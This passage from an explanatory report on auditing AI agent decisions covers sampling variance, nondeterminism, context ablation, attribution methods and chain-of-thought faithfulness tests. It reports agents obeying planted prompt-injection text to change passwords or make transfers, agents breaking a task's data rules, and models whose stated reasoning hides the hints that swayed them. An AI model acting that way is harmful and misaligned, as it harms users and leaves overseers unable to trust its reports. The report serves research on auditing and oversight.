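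The last two columns come from the same variance. If the agent has probability p of following the instruction from some point, two runs from there disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance in the outcome from that point. On the travel tasks, the reasoning agent followed the instruction 44 percent of the time, so the total variance was 0.246. About 65 percent of that, or 0.16, arose after reading, so two runs disagreed 32 percent of the time. On the office tasks, a similar proportion arose after reading, but the agent followed the instruction so rarely that the total variance was small, and two runs agreed 94 percent of the time. An agent can therefore be predictable even when reading fixes only a small share of the variance.

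Across the reasoning models tested, two runs of the same task disagreed up to 35 percent of the time. Identifying the more likely outcome by majority vote with 90 percent probability would take 3 runs of Qwen3-8B with reasoning on a banking task, 7 on a Slack task and 11 on a travel task. Using single runs can also make a small effect appear to go in the wrong direction. Reasoning lowered the rate of following instructions on travel tasks by 4.6 percentage points, but an experiment with one run per task would show an increase 14 percent of the time.

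### Whether the sampling settings explain the change

The recommended settings for Qwen3-8B are a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8 without reasoning, and a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 with reasoning. The fall in the share might therefore have come from the settings. To check, Jia and colleagues ran the agent on the banking tasks without reasoning but with the settings for the reasoning mode. The share barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.90. When they turned reasoning on and kept those settings, it fell to 0.66.

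Changing only the settings barely changed the propensities at individual starting points, with a correlation of 0.98 between old and new values. The correlation between the two modes was only 0.61, so reasoning also changed which starting points led the agent to follow the instruction.

Longer output doesn't explain the fall either. Jia and colleagues tried three versions of the planted text on the banking tasks, and the agent wrote about 1,100 to 1,200 tokens of reasoning for each. Yet reasoning lowered the share by 0.25 for one version, 0.10 for another and 0.06 for the third. The researchers suggest that the share falls most when the text gives the agent a real conflict to weigh, but they haven't tested this explanation.

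Other models gave different results:

| Model | Tasks | Share fixed by reading, without reasoning | With reasoning | Rate of following the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Banking | 0.81 | 0.64 | 94% → 69% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Banking | 0.53 | 0.30 | 6% → 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Banking, Slack | 0.52 | 0.39 | 62% → 80% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Banking, Slack | 0.25 | 0.25 | 13% → 12% |
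| Llama-3.1-8B | Banking, Slack | 0.74 | no reasoning mode | not applicable |

The falls for Qwen3-14B and Gemini could be due to chance, since their confidence intervals include zero, although Qwen3-14B's fall is clear on AgentDojo's stricter measure. SmolLM3 was erratic in both modes. In one run it wrote that the planted request was unrelated to its task, then made the requested transfer in its next call. Even when an agent doesn't reason, an observer can't assume that what the agent read settled its decision, and has to measure this for each agent.

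### How the decision forms during the reasoning

Where runs from the same starting point disagreed, Jia and colleagues cut each run's reasoning partway through and had the agent continue from the cut four times. The four continuations should all end the same way if the text before the cut had settled the decision, and vary as much as new runs from the starting point if it had settled nothing. What the agent had read left some of the variance unexplained, and the table gives the share of that remainder explained by the reasoning up to each cut.

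| Reasoning written | Qwen3-8B, banking | Qwen3-8B, Slack | Qwen3-14B, banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 70% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

On the banking tasks, reading alone fixed 0.66 of the variance for Qwen3-8B, and this share rose to 0.78, 0.84 and 0.87 after 30, 50 and 70 percent of the reasoning. The larger model's decision changed little in the middle of its reasoning, and much of it formed between the 50 and 70 percent marks.

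Runs that share a starting point differ only in what the agent has written since, so that text must account for the difference in how they continue. The reasoning therefore helped determine these agents' decisions, rather than only justifying decisions that reading had already settled. But the text can affect the outcome without mentioning it. In one banking run, the agent spent the first half of its reasoning on last month's bill and concluded that the user's message was unclear, without mentioning a password or the planted text. The original run and all four continuations from that point then changed the account password, as instructed in the planted text. If the agent still had a 0.5 chance of changing the password at that point, all five would do so one time in 32, and the researchers picked this case from 127 runs, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't prove it. Finding which sentences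 mattered would also take finer resampling than cutting the reasoning at fixed fractions.

All these results come from one benchmark and one kind of decision. Other decisions, such as a refund, might be settled at a different stage. Apart from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the models are small, and none is among the strongest of late 2026. Four runs per point give only a rough estimate, because an agent with a propensity of 0.9 acts the same way all four times in 66 percent of cases. Most of the other models continued from histories that Qwen3-8B had written without reasoning, which they might never have produced themselves. Jia and colleagues predicted in advance that reasoning would lower the share, which makes that result more credible, but they added the experiment with cut reasoning after seeing the first results.

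### Why temperature zero still allows variation

Replaying the agent at temperature zero removes the random draw but doesn't eliminate chance, because the scores can still change slightly between runs.

Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A network performs very many additions to compute its scores.

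Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that the order changes mainly because of batch size. A server handles several users' requests together, and the number of requests determines how it divides up the additions. The kettle agent's scores can therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are using the server. The article also rules out a common theory, that the order changes because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable sequence, by showing that repeating the same multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor (GPU) gives identical results.

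A difference in the last digit of a word's score usually has no effect. But if two candidate words, such as "so" and "but", have almost the same score, it can reverse their order, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. The agent then continues from a different word. *LLM-42* (2026) found that, for most requests, the two outputs shared almost no further stretch of text after the first differing token.

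Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The 1,000 answers first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City.

Later work found that the number and type of GPUs can also change the output, and that reasoning models are especially sensitive to this (*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, got different outputs from the same model on the same hardware by switching between two 16-bit number formats. Such changes in setup don't always affect the output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt alone and in four kinds of batch, and only the batch of eight gave a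 different output, starting at the 58th token.

Setting the temperature to zero mostly delays the point where two runs of an agent first differ. For one of the programming agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, it moved the median first difference from the 5th token to the 56th. Across all their agents, overall scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the usual settings. Some agents do repeat the same actions, though. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four agents answer 20 questions five times each at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same sequence of actions in all five runs of each question, while Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3 different sequences per question.

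Even if temperature zero removed all variation, it would be a poor setting for explaining a decision made at another temperature. One agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved 31.4 percent of its tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4 percent at zero. If the kettle agent approved the refund at temperature 1, its behaviour at zero may be weak evidence of how likely that approval was.

### What seeds and batch-invariant kernels provide

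A kernel is a low-level routine that performs one kind of calculation on a GPU. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order however many requests share the server. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The kernels are slower, though. A test that took 26 seconds with standard software took 55 seconds with the first version and 42 with an improved one. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that providers of serving software have begun to adopt such kernels. The kernels don't guarantee the same output on different hardware or with a different software version.

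Du and colleagues tested a partial remedy that takes less computation. It recalculates the last step at higher precision when the top two scores are close. On one type of GPU, it raised the share of outputs that matched exactly across the two number formats by 22 to 36 percentage points and took about 4 percent longer. The benefit disappeared in batches of eight or more requests.

A seed is the starting value of the random-number generator. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with the same seed, context, settings and numerical conditions will produce the same text even at temperature 1. Some commercial providers accept a seed but promise only to try to reproduce the output, since their systems may change. A seed controls only the random draws. Web pages can still change and databases can still time out, so an observer who wants an exact repeat also has to save and replay their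 responses.

With a seed, batch-invariant kernels and saved tool results, an investigator can recreate a recorded run word for word. This is a good test of whether the record is complete, and it preserves the noise that the Gumbel-max method needs. But it doesn't measure propensity. If the kettle agent approved the refund, every replay with the same seed will approve it too, whether the agent's propensity to approve was 0.99 or 0.05. To tell these cases apart, the investigator has to rerun the agent from the same context with different seeds.

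### How much whole runs vary

Most studies of repeated runs restart the task from the beginning, so their results combine the variation from every step. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times on the same 500 programming tasks, its best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results on individual tasks varied much more. One agent solved 34.4 percent of tasks on an average attempt. With five attempts, it would solve 52.9 percent at least once but only 15.5 percent every time, so it would solve 37.4 percent on some attempts but not others.

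The variation is concentrated in some tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one programming agent five times on 32 test cases. It passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. An agent's average reliability is therefore a poor guide to whether chance decided a particular case.

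Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. The standard deviation of the accuracy measure across identical runs (0.0107) exceeded the gap between the best and worst combinations' averages (0.0095). Comparisons based on three runs of each combination favoured the weaker one 28 to 44 percent of the time. The models ran on outside providers' servers, where software, load and routing could change without notice, so some of this variation may have come from the servers rather than from sampling.

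Reproducing a rare action takes far more reruns than reproducing a common one. In 10 of the 312 runs (3.2 percent), the agent broke the task's rules on using data, and those runs included the seven highest scores. An investigator who reran an agent that breaks the rules at that rate ten times would have a 72 percent chance of seeing no violation, and might wrongly conclude that the original violation couldn't happen again.

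Newer models also vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026) tested recent programming agents on changing web applications and ran each commercial model three times. It concludes that a gap of about 0.01, such as the one between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, is too small to rank the models.

Runs tend to diverge early. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, collected 1,140 runs of six models with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input, so that only the model could cause variation. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two tool calls in 60 percent of cases. Mehta found large differences between models in 8,000 runs on questions that required searching for documents. By the second step, Llama 3.1 70B had taken different actions in different runs on 50.5 percent of questions, compared with 4 to 6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

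Many of these differences don't affect the outcome. On a scale where 1 means identical, Yagubyan's agents scored 0.87 for using the same tools in the same order and 0.69 for giving the tools the same inputs. Variation in inputs, such as different search terms or date formats, had no clear relationship with success, but agents with more consistent tool sequences got 90.2 percent of runs right, compared with 61.2 percent for the rest. An observer of the kettle agent should count refunds and refusals, because two runs that search for the order in different words may still reach the same decision.

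Consistency doesn't show that a decision was correct, but it makes luck a less likely explanation. In Mehta's study, 61 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors were on questions where it followed at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs, compared with 25 percent for Llama. An agent that makes the same mistake by the same route nearly every time probably does so because of the question, the documents or the model itself.

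However, a configuration problem can make an agent's decision look firmer than it is. Gemini 3 Pro at first repeated the same actions in more than 99 percent of runs at a temperature of 0.7. Mehta found that the service wasn't fully applying the temperature unless top-p was also set below 1. With top-p at 0.95, the model averaged 3.2 different sequences of actions in ten runs.

### Uneven odds

When an agent approves a refund in some runs and refuses it in others, the two outcomes are rarely equally likely. Even telling a model to choose at random doesn't make the odds even. Gu and colleagues, who found the bias in the server-inspection test described earlier, also asked models for random numbers. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3 answered 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100.

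When asked for a digit from 0 to 9, Qwen3-8B assigned 66 percent of the probability to a single digit. Before it was trained to be an assistant, the model gave each digit between 5 and 14 percent, which suggests that this training caused much of the bias. Changing the temperature within the usual range didn't correct the bias. At extremely high temperatures the choices were still uneven, and the models often failed to give their answer in the required format.

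The order of the options also matters. The model favoured "up" when the researchers listed "left, right, up, down, fire", but favoured "left" and "right" when they moved "up" and "down" to the front. The most capable models had difficulty producing randomness themselves, but they could convert a random number into a correct choice if someone supplied the number.

Suppose the retailer tells the kettle agent to approve borderline claims at random, half the time, and the agent approves 96 out of 100. If it mostly refuses once the retailer swaps the order of "approve" and "refuse" in the instructions, the order of those two words is part of the reason for the approvals. Rerunning the agent with the original instructions would never reveal this, because the order would be the same in every run.

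## Removing or changing what the agent saw

Rerunning the kettle agent from an unchanged context shows how often it approves the refund, but not which part of the context leads it to approve. To find that out, an observer has to change the context. In an ablation, the observer removes or neutralises one input and checks whether the decision changes.

### One item at a time

In leave-one-out ablation, the observer divides the context into items, such as the customer's message, the receipt, the order record and the policy. They remove one item, measure the effect on the decision, and put the item back before removing the next. With n items, this takes n measurements, plus one with the context intact.

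One way to measure the effect is to score the likelihood of the action the agent took. The observer keeps the recorded text of the refund call and has the model compute the probability of writing exactly that text, with and without the item. The score for item i is

score(i) = log p(action | full context) − log p(action | context without i)

One pass through the network gives the probability of every token in the recorded call. This involves no sampling, so repeating it gives the same probabilities apart from rounding. Another method is to rerun the agent many times from each context and count the approvals. Each rerun includes new reasoning and perhaps many new tool calls.

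The two measurements can disagree. Suppose reruns show that the agent approves with probability 0.6 with the receipt and 0.4 without it. In the recorded run, the agent wrote that a refund was fair and then approved it. If the observer deletes the receipt but keeps this reasoning, the probability of approval may fall only from 0.99 to 0.98, because the reasoning already commits the agent to approving. Judged by the likelihood score, the receipt then has almost no effect, even if it led to the reasoning. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The age depends on the source document only through the previous sentence, so removing the document may barely change the likelihood of the stated age.

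A likelihood score can also overstate an item's influence on the agent's decision. The refund call contains an order number, which the agent can't know without the order record. Deleting the record makes the recorded call very improbable, even if the agent would still have decided to refund the customer. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent whose decision to cancel a booking came from the policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number came from the customer's first request. An observer therefore has to specify which aspect of the action to explain.

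Counting outcomes avoids both problems because it ignores wording and includes any influence that passes through the reasoning. But it takes more compute and is subject to sampling noise.

### Random subsets

Leave-one-out ablation fails when an approval is overdetermined, as with the receipt and the photograph of the cracked lid. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff among players, handles this case by testing each item in different company. It is the item's average effect over every order in which someone could add the items:

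φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is any subset of the other items, and v(S) is the outcome with only that subset present. If the receipt is added before the photograph, it raises the probability of approval from 0.1 to 0.9. If it is added after, it doesn't change the probability. The receipt and the photograph therefore each have a value of 0.4.

Now suppose the agent needs both items, approving with probability 0.9 if it has both and 0.1 otherwise. Leave-one-out ablation gives each item a score of 0.8, and these add up to twice the total effect. The Shapley values are again 0.4 each. Shapley values always add up to the total effect, but here they are the same as for an agent that needs only one of the items. The observer has to look at the results for the individual subsets to tell the two agents apart.

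In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) checked the calculation on a simulated run that ended badly only if two particular steps both went wrong. The estimated values were 0.44 and 0.45, and the total was 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91.

The number of subsets doubles with each added item, from 256 for eight items to more than a quadrillion for fifty, so in practice the observer tests a random sample. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) applies this to the tools an agent may use. It gives the agent the same question with different sets of tools and scores each reply by how similar its meaning is to that of the reply with all tools available. It first removes each tool on its own, then samples half of the remaining subsets, which takes about 130 calls for eight tools.

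Horovicz tested the program with GPT-4o-mini on arithmetic, share-price and encyclopedia questions. Removing the highest-scoring tool lowered the similarity by an average of 0.67, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool. After Horovicz added four irrelevant tools, the expected tool still ranked first for six of seven questions. Scores were fairly stable across three repeats, although the calculator's score on one sum varied between 0.74 and 0.98. The program samples only one reply per subset, so some of this variation may come from the agent's randomness.

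These were easy cases, because each question clearly called for one tool. Text similarity would also be a poor measure for the kettle agent, since a polite approval and a polite refusal can share most of their words. The observer would do better to count decisions. Horovicz acknowledges that the scores don't account for how tools work together, the order of calls or multi-turn conversations.

### Predicting the effect of a removal

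ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced, needs far fewer subsets because it assumes that the items' effects simply add up. It works as follows:

1. Split the context into sentences and make, say, 32 copies, dropping each sentence from each copy with probability one half.
2. Compute the likelihood of the original response, p, from each copy.
3. Fit a formula that predicts log(p / (1 − p)) as a constant plus a weight for every sentence present.
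4. Use the weights as the sentences' scores.

This simple formula is a surrogate model, which stands in for the language model when predicting what a removal would do. The fitting procedure assumes that few sentences matter and pushes most weights to zero. The number of copies needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In one example, 32 copies were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

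Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on answers and summaries by two small models, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the likelihood of the response fell. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including scores based on the model's attention to each sentence. When the context contained a planted instruction that had changed the response, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95 percent of the time. Attributing a response takes about 32 times as much computation as generating it, but the passes can run in parallel, and the same passes can be used for every statement in the response.

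The additive formula can fail when items interact, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding out a few ablated copies to check its predictions. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) object that surrogate models offer no formal guarantee of accuracy. Their method estimates all the leave-one-out effects to within an error ε using a number of calls proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε, however long the prompt is, and they prove that no method with the same kind of access can do substantially better. The guarantee requires the model to respond smoothly to partial removals, with only small interactions among many pieces. They found behaviour consistent with this in a one-billion-parameter model. The method also needs access to the network's internal calculations, so customers of a commercial model can't use it.

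### Steps first, then sentences

An agent's context has an order that a set of documents lacks, and Qian and colleagues' method, published in early 2026, makes use of it. They take the recorded action and compute its likelihood from the first step alone, then from the first two, and so on. A step's score is its gain:

gain(i) = log p(action | steps 1 to i) − log p(action | steps 1 to i − 1)

If the log-likelihood of the refund call is −9 after the customer's message and −4 after the receipt, the receipt's gain is 5. This stage takes one pass per step.

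The method then scores each sentence in the steps with the largest gains. One measure, "drop", is how much the log-likelihood falls when the sentence is removed from the history up to that step. The other, "hold", is the log-likelihood given only the sentence minus the log-likelihood given that whole history. The final score is the sum of the two. The whole-history term cancels, so the score is the log-likelihood given only the sentence minus the log-likelihood given the history without it. This requires two passes per sentence.

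Qian and colleagues ran the method on eight recorded runs of an agent based on Llama 3.1 70B. One agent had instructions to discourage expensive purchases but recommended a $1,000 chair. The largest gain came from an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. The top sentence was about earning $800 with the laptop.

Five people marked the sentences they thought had most likely contributed to each action, and the researchers kept those that all five had chosen. The method's top-ranked sentence was among those sentences 93.75 percent of the time, against 81.25 percent for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. These percentages correspond to 15 and 13 hits out of 16, a difference of only two cases. The test also measures agreement with human readers, who can't observe what influenced the model.

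*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares leave-one-out with the step-by-step gain on a much larger scale, but does not include the sentence stage. Language models helped label the main cause of each action, and people reviewed the labels. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first.

| What the agent did | Trajectories | Step-by-step gain | Leave-one-out |
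|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out the user's task | 409 | 62% | 37% |
| Took an unsafe action | 531 | 34% | 54% |
| Refused on safety grounds | 409 | 15% | 70% |
| All | 1,349 | 37% | 54% |

Both methods did worse when other steps separated the cause from the action. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out found 85 percent of causes that came immediately before the action but only 37 percent of earlier ones. It did worst on ordinary tasks with an earlier cause, where it found 12 percent, probably because later steps repeat the user's request, so removing the original changes little. The step-by-step gain has the opposite bias, since it tends to credit the first appearance of a fact and give little credit to later copies.

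Liu and colleagues wanted a method that needed less computation. They used small open models to analyse runs by GPT-4.1, whose internals they couldn't access. Their method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which shows how sensitive the choice is to every token at once. Leave-one-out took about 41 passes per action, and ContextCite, set to use more copies, took 64. With IBM's Granite as the small model, the new method ranked the labelled source first 57 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for leave-one-out. With a Qwen model, leave-one-out did better, at 45 percent compared with 38. The new method also had the advantage of receiving the auditor's question, which the older ones don't use.

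Liu and colleagues say that their labels trace the visible basis of an action, such as the policy that permits it, rather than its causes inside the model. Such labels are useful for an audit, but a policy can justify a refund that the agent would have issued even without that policy. Chaduvula and colleagues were similarly cautious about older feature-scoring methods, which identified the kinds of behaviour that correlated with success across many agent runs but couldn't reliably locate what had gone wrong in one failed run.

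### How many runs it takes

Likelihood scores for fifty observations take 51 passes, but counting outcomes takes far more computation. Suppose again that the agent approves with probability 0.6 with the receipt and 0.4 without it. The usual formula for the number of runs in each condition is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The value z₁ = 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5 percent, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the real difference (80 percent power). The result is 7.85 × 0.48 / 0.04 = 94.2, so the observer needs 95 runs with the receipt and 95 without.

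With 30 runs per condition, the margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(0.48 / 30), or about 25 percentage points. A measured fall of 20 points would be compatible with anything from a true fall of 45 points to a true rise of 5.

| Approval with the item | Approval without it | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | about 7 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 95 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 389 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. In Bjarnason and colleagues' figures for comparing programming agents, detecting an improvement of 2 percentage points takes about 9 runs of a whole benchmark, and detecting an improvement of 1 point takes 36.

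Suppose the agent read fifty observations before it acted, and the observer removes each in turn. Running each of the 51 contexts 95 times takes 4,845 runs. This is too few, because with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, two or three of fifty irrelevant observations would appear to matter. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent among the fifty tests, which raises z₁ to 3.29 and the requirement to 205 runs per context, or 10,455 in total.

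With only 30 runs per context, the largest apparent drop in approval rate from removing any one of 49 irrelevant observations will typically be about 20 points, through chance alone. If removing the receipt really lowers the rate by 20 points, an observer who reports the largest effect will name the wrong observation about half the time.

Some published procedures use very few runs. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) remove a piece of information and sample four new answers. They count the information as influential if at most one of the four matches the original answer, count it as not influential if three or four match, and leave the case unscored if two match. This works well when removing the information changes the answer nearly every time. But if the chance of repeating the original answer is 0.6 with or without the information, the rule misclassifies it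 as influential 18 percent of the time.

*CausalFlow* (2026) goes further and accepts a single success as evidence. It replaces a step in a failed run with a corrected version, reruns everything after it, and holds the step responsible if any of several corrections leads to success. If the agent would succeed in 30 percent of fresh runs, three attempts would produce at least one success 66 percent of the time, even if the corrections did nothing.

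The observer can reduce the number of runs by using likelihood scores to choose five candidate observations and rerunning the agent only for those. With the stricter threshold for five tests, this takes 141 runs for each of six contexts, or 846 in total. But by relying on likelihood scores, the observer may discard an observation that influenced the decision through the agent's reasoning.

Giving both conditions the same random seeds can also help, but only until the two runs diverge. *TRACER* (2026), a system that learns how much of each tool's output an agent should keep, uses three shared seeds to measure the effect of keeping one output in full. Its predictions of this effect had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the measured values.

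### When the edit itself misleads

More runs don't help if the observer makes the wrong edit. Suppose five documents contain the same fact, and the agent approves with probability 0.9 if it reads at least one and 0.1 if it reads none. Removing one document shows no effect, however many runs the observer does. The Shapley value divides the effect of 0.8 into 0.16 for each document. A ContextCite-style fit on plain probabilities gives each only 0.05, because removing a document changes the probability only when the other four are also missing, which is one case in sixteen. Removing all five together reveals the full effect, but the observer first has to recognise that they overlap. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which studies models that answer from retrieved documents, notes that one step in its calculation assumes the documents are independent,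 although documents retrieved for the same question often overlap.

Removal can also leave a context that makes no sense. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of three sentences about where John lives, where Charlie lives and where "he" sometimes travels. If the sentence about Charlie is removed, "he" refers to John. Similarly, if the kettle agent's record still contains the line "I have checked the receipt" after the receipt has been removed, the agent may refuse because something seems wrong with the case. The observer would then credit the receipt with an effect that the inconsistency caused.

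A common alternative to deleting an item is to replace it. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) reports that omitting words often breaks the grammar and makes the output erratic, so its method has a language model write a neutral substitute that fits the sentence. This keeps the context natural, but the choice of substitute determines what the test measures. Replacing the receipt with one dated 20 days ago tests whether the missed deadline mattered, while replacing it with a note that the customer attached no receipt tests whether proof of purchase mattered. An observer can therefore choose substitutes to separate one possible motive from another. Trying several substitutes shows whether the result depends on the wording of one.

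Editing an early observation also changes what the agent sees later. Without the receipt, the kettle agent might ask for other proof of purchase, and the customer might send a bank statement. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) proves a version of this for teams of agents, showing that if later agents see an action word for word, replacing it with a null action changes which observations can occur afterwards. The approval rate without the receipt therefore measures the receipt's total effect, including the effect of any bank statement the agent obtains instead. The rate also depends on how the simulated customer behaves, since the real one never answered that request.

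To trace a decision to one of the agent's own steps, Shah has the agent choose again at that step instead of deleting it. The program keeps everything before the step and lets the run continue from the new choice. But the agent then also makes every later choice again, so an irrelevant early step appears to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still changes the outcome by more than the margin of error.

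Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, uses an artificial four-step run to show how severe the confusion can be. The second step retrieves a value, the fourth acts on it, and the other two do nothing. Resampling the idle first step changes the expected outcome by exactly as much as resampling the decisive second step, so the two cannot be told apart by the size of their effects, however many runs are made.

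When Mahale kept the random draws of the later steps fixed, the idle steps had a measured effect of exactly zero. But so did the decisive step in about one run in ten, because its direct influence on the outcome and its influence through the fourth step cancelled out. A measured effect of zero therefore doesn't prove that a step had no influence.

An observer can also freeze the later actions as the agent originally took them, which isolates the direct effect of the edited step. In Mahale's example, when the new choice changed the retrieved value, the agent would have taken the frozen fourth action only 10 percent of the time. Likewise, if an observer replaces the kettle agent's receipt but forces the agent to repeat its original database searches, the agent continues from a history it would rarely have produced.

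## Comparing the reasons a model states with the ones its choices reveal

Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it matches what influenced the decision. The kettle agent wrote that a refund was fair because the lid was cracked on arrival. Suppose an observer edits the context and finds that removing the crack hardly changes the approval rate, while removing the receipt lowers it sharply. The agent's stated reason would then be unfaithful, even though the lid was cracked and a crack is a good ground for a refund.

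To check whether a model's stated reasons are faithful, researchers need to know independently what influenced its decision. They either plant an influence themselves or infer the influences from many choices.

### Planting a hint

In the hint test, a researcher asks a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the hint changes the model's answer to C, the researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions the professor. If the chain of thought argues for C only from the subject matter, the researcher counts it as unfaithful.

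Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, the prompt began with worked examples whose correct answer was always (A). The pattern shifted the models' answers to new questions, but their explanations didn't mention it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. According to Young's summary of their results in *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

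Young then tested 12 models that anyone can download, using similar hints on 498 questions. The answer moved to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. A judge, here another language model that read the reasoning, found that it acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost no relationship with the models' size. It also varied with the hint and with the method of judging:

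| Hint | Acknowledged, according to one judge | According to a phrase search and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

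The first method tested whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second counted any telltale phrase, such as a reference to the professor's belief, and passed only the remaining cases to three other models. The professor's hint had the second-lowest rate by the first method and the highest by the second, probably because the reasoning often mentioned the professor and then justified the answer on other grounds.

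*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) has a judge label whether the reasoning never mentions the hint, mentions it but justifies the answer on the answer's merits, or uses it as a reason, for example to break a tie. In the second case, a reader learns that the hint was there but may get a false account of its role. A further check is to paste the reasoning into a prompt without the hint and see whether it still leads to the hinted answer.

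### Answers that move by chance

A hint test also has to allow for sampling noise. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70 percent of the time and picks each of the three wrong options, including C, 10 percent of the time. If a researcher asks it twice with no hint, the chance that the first answer isn't C and the second is C is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent. A test that compares one plain answer with one hinted answer would count all these changes as effects of the hint, and would then mark the reasoning as unfaithful for leaving out a hint that had no effect. Young compared single answers, but at temperature zero, where fewer answers change by chance.

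*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a project at Redwood Research, used an automated research system, following a human's design, to repeat Yanda Chen's test on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Every Claude model still followed the hints, though less often than older models and less often when the hint was wrong. Anthropic had stated in documents accompanying its recent models that the test no longer worked because those models rarely used the hints. In one version of the test, a small square marked the correct option in ten worked examples and then a wrong option in the real question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose that wrong option 24 percent of the time.

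All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. But the test gave correct hints only on questions the model had got wrong without help, and a model sometimes gets such a question right on a second attempt without using the hint. It then has no reason to mention the hint. The project therefore asked each of these questions five times in total without the hint, and dropped the roughly 41 percent that the model answered correctly at least once. The median gap fell to 19 points, so chance had probably produced a good part of the original gap. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released a filter that similarly makes tests of this type less sensitive to cases where noise dominates.

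The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most of the other models and rarely mentioned the hints. However, OpenAI releases only a summary of their reasoning, and a summary can leave out a mention that was in the full text. Google also releases only summaries for its Gemini models, as does Anthropic for its newest models.

The choice of judge had a large effect here too. With Claude Opus 4.8 as judge, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning appeared faithful far more often than the 39 percent Yanda Chen's group had reported. Young's figure for the same model, 74.8 percent, is also much higher. When the project had Claude 3 Opus, an older model, judge the same transcripts, the result was close to 39 percent. Nobody has correct labels for these transcripts, so differences between published rates may reflect the judges as much as the models.

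### Cues that arrive through tools

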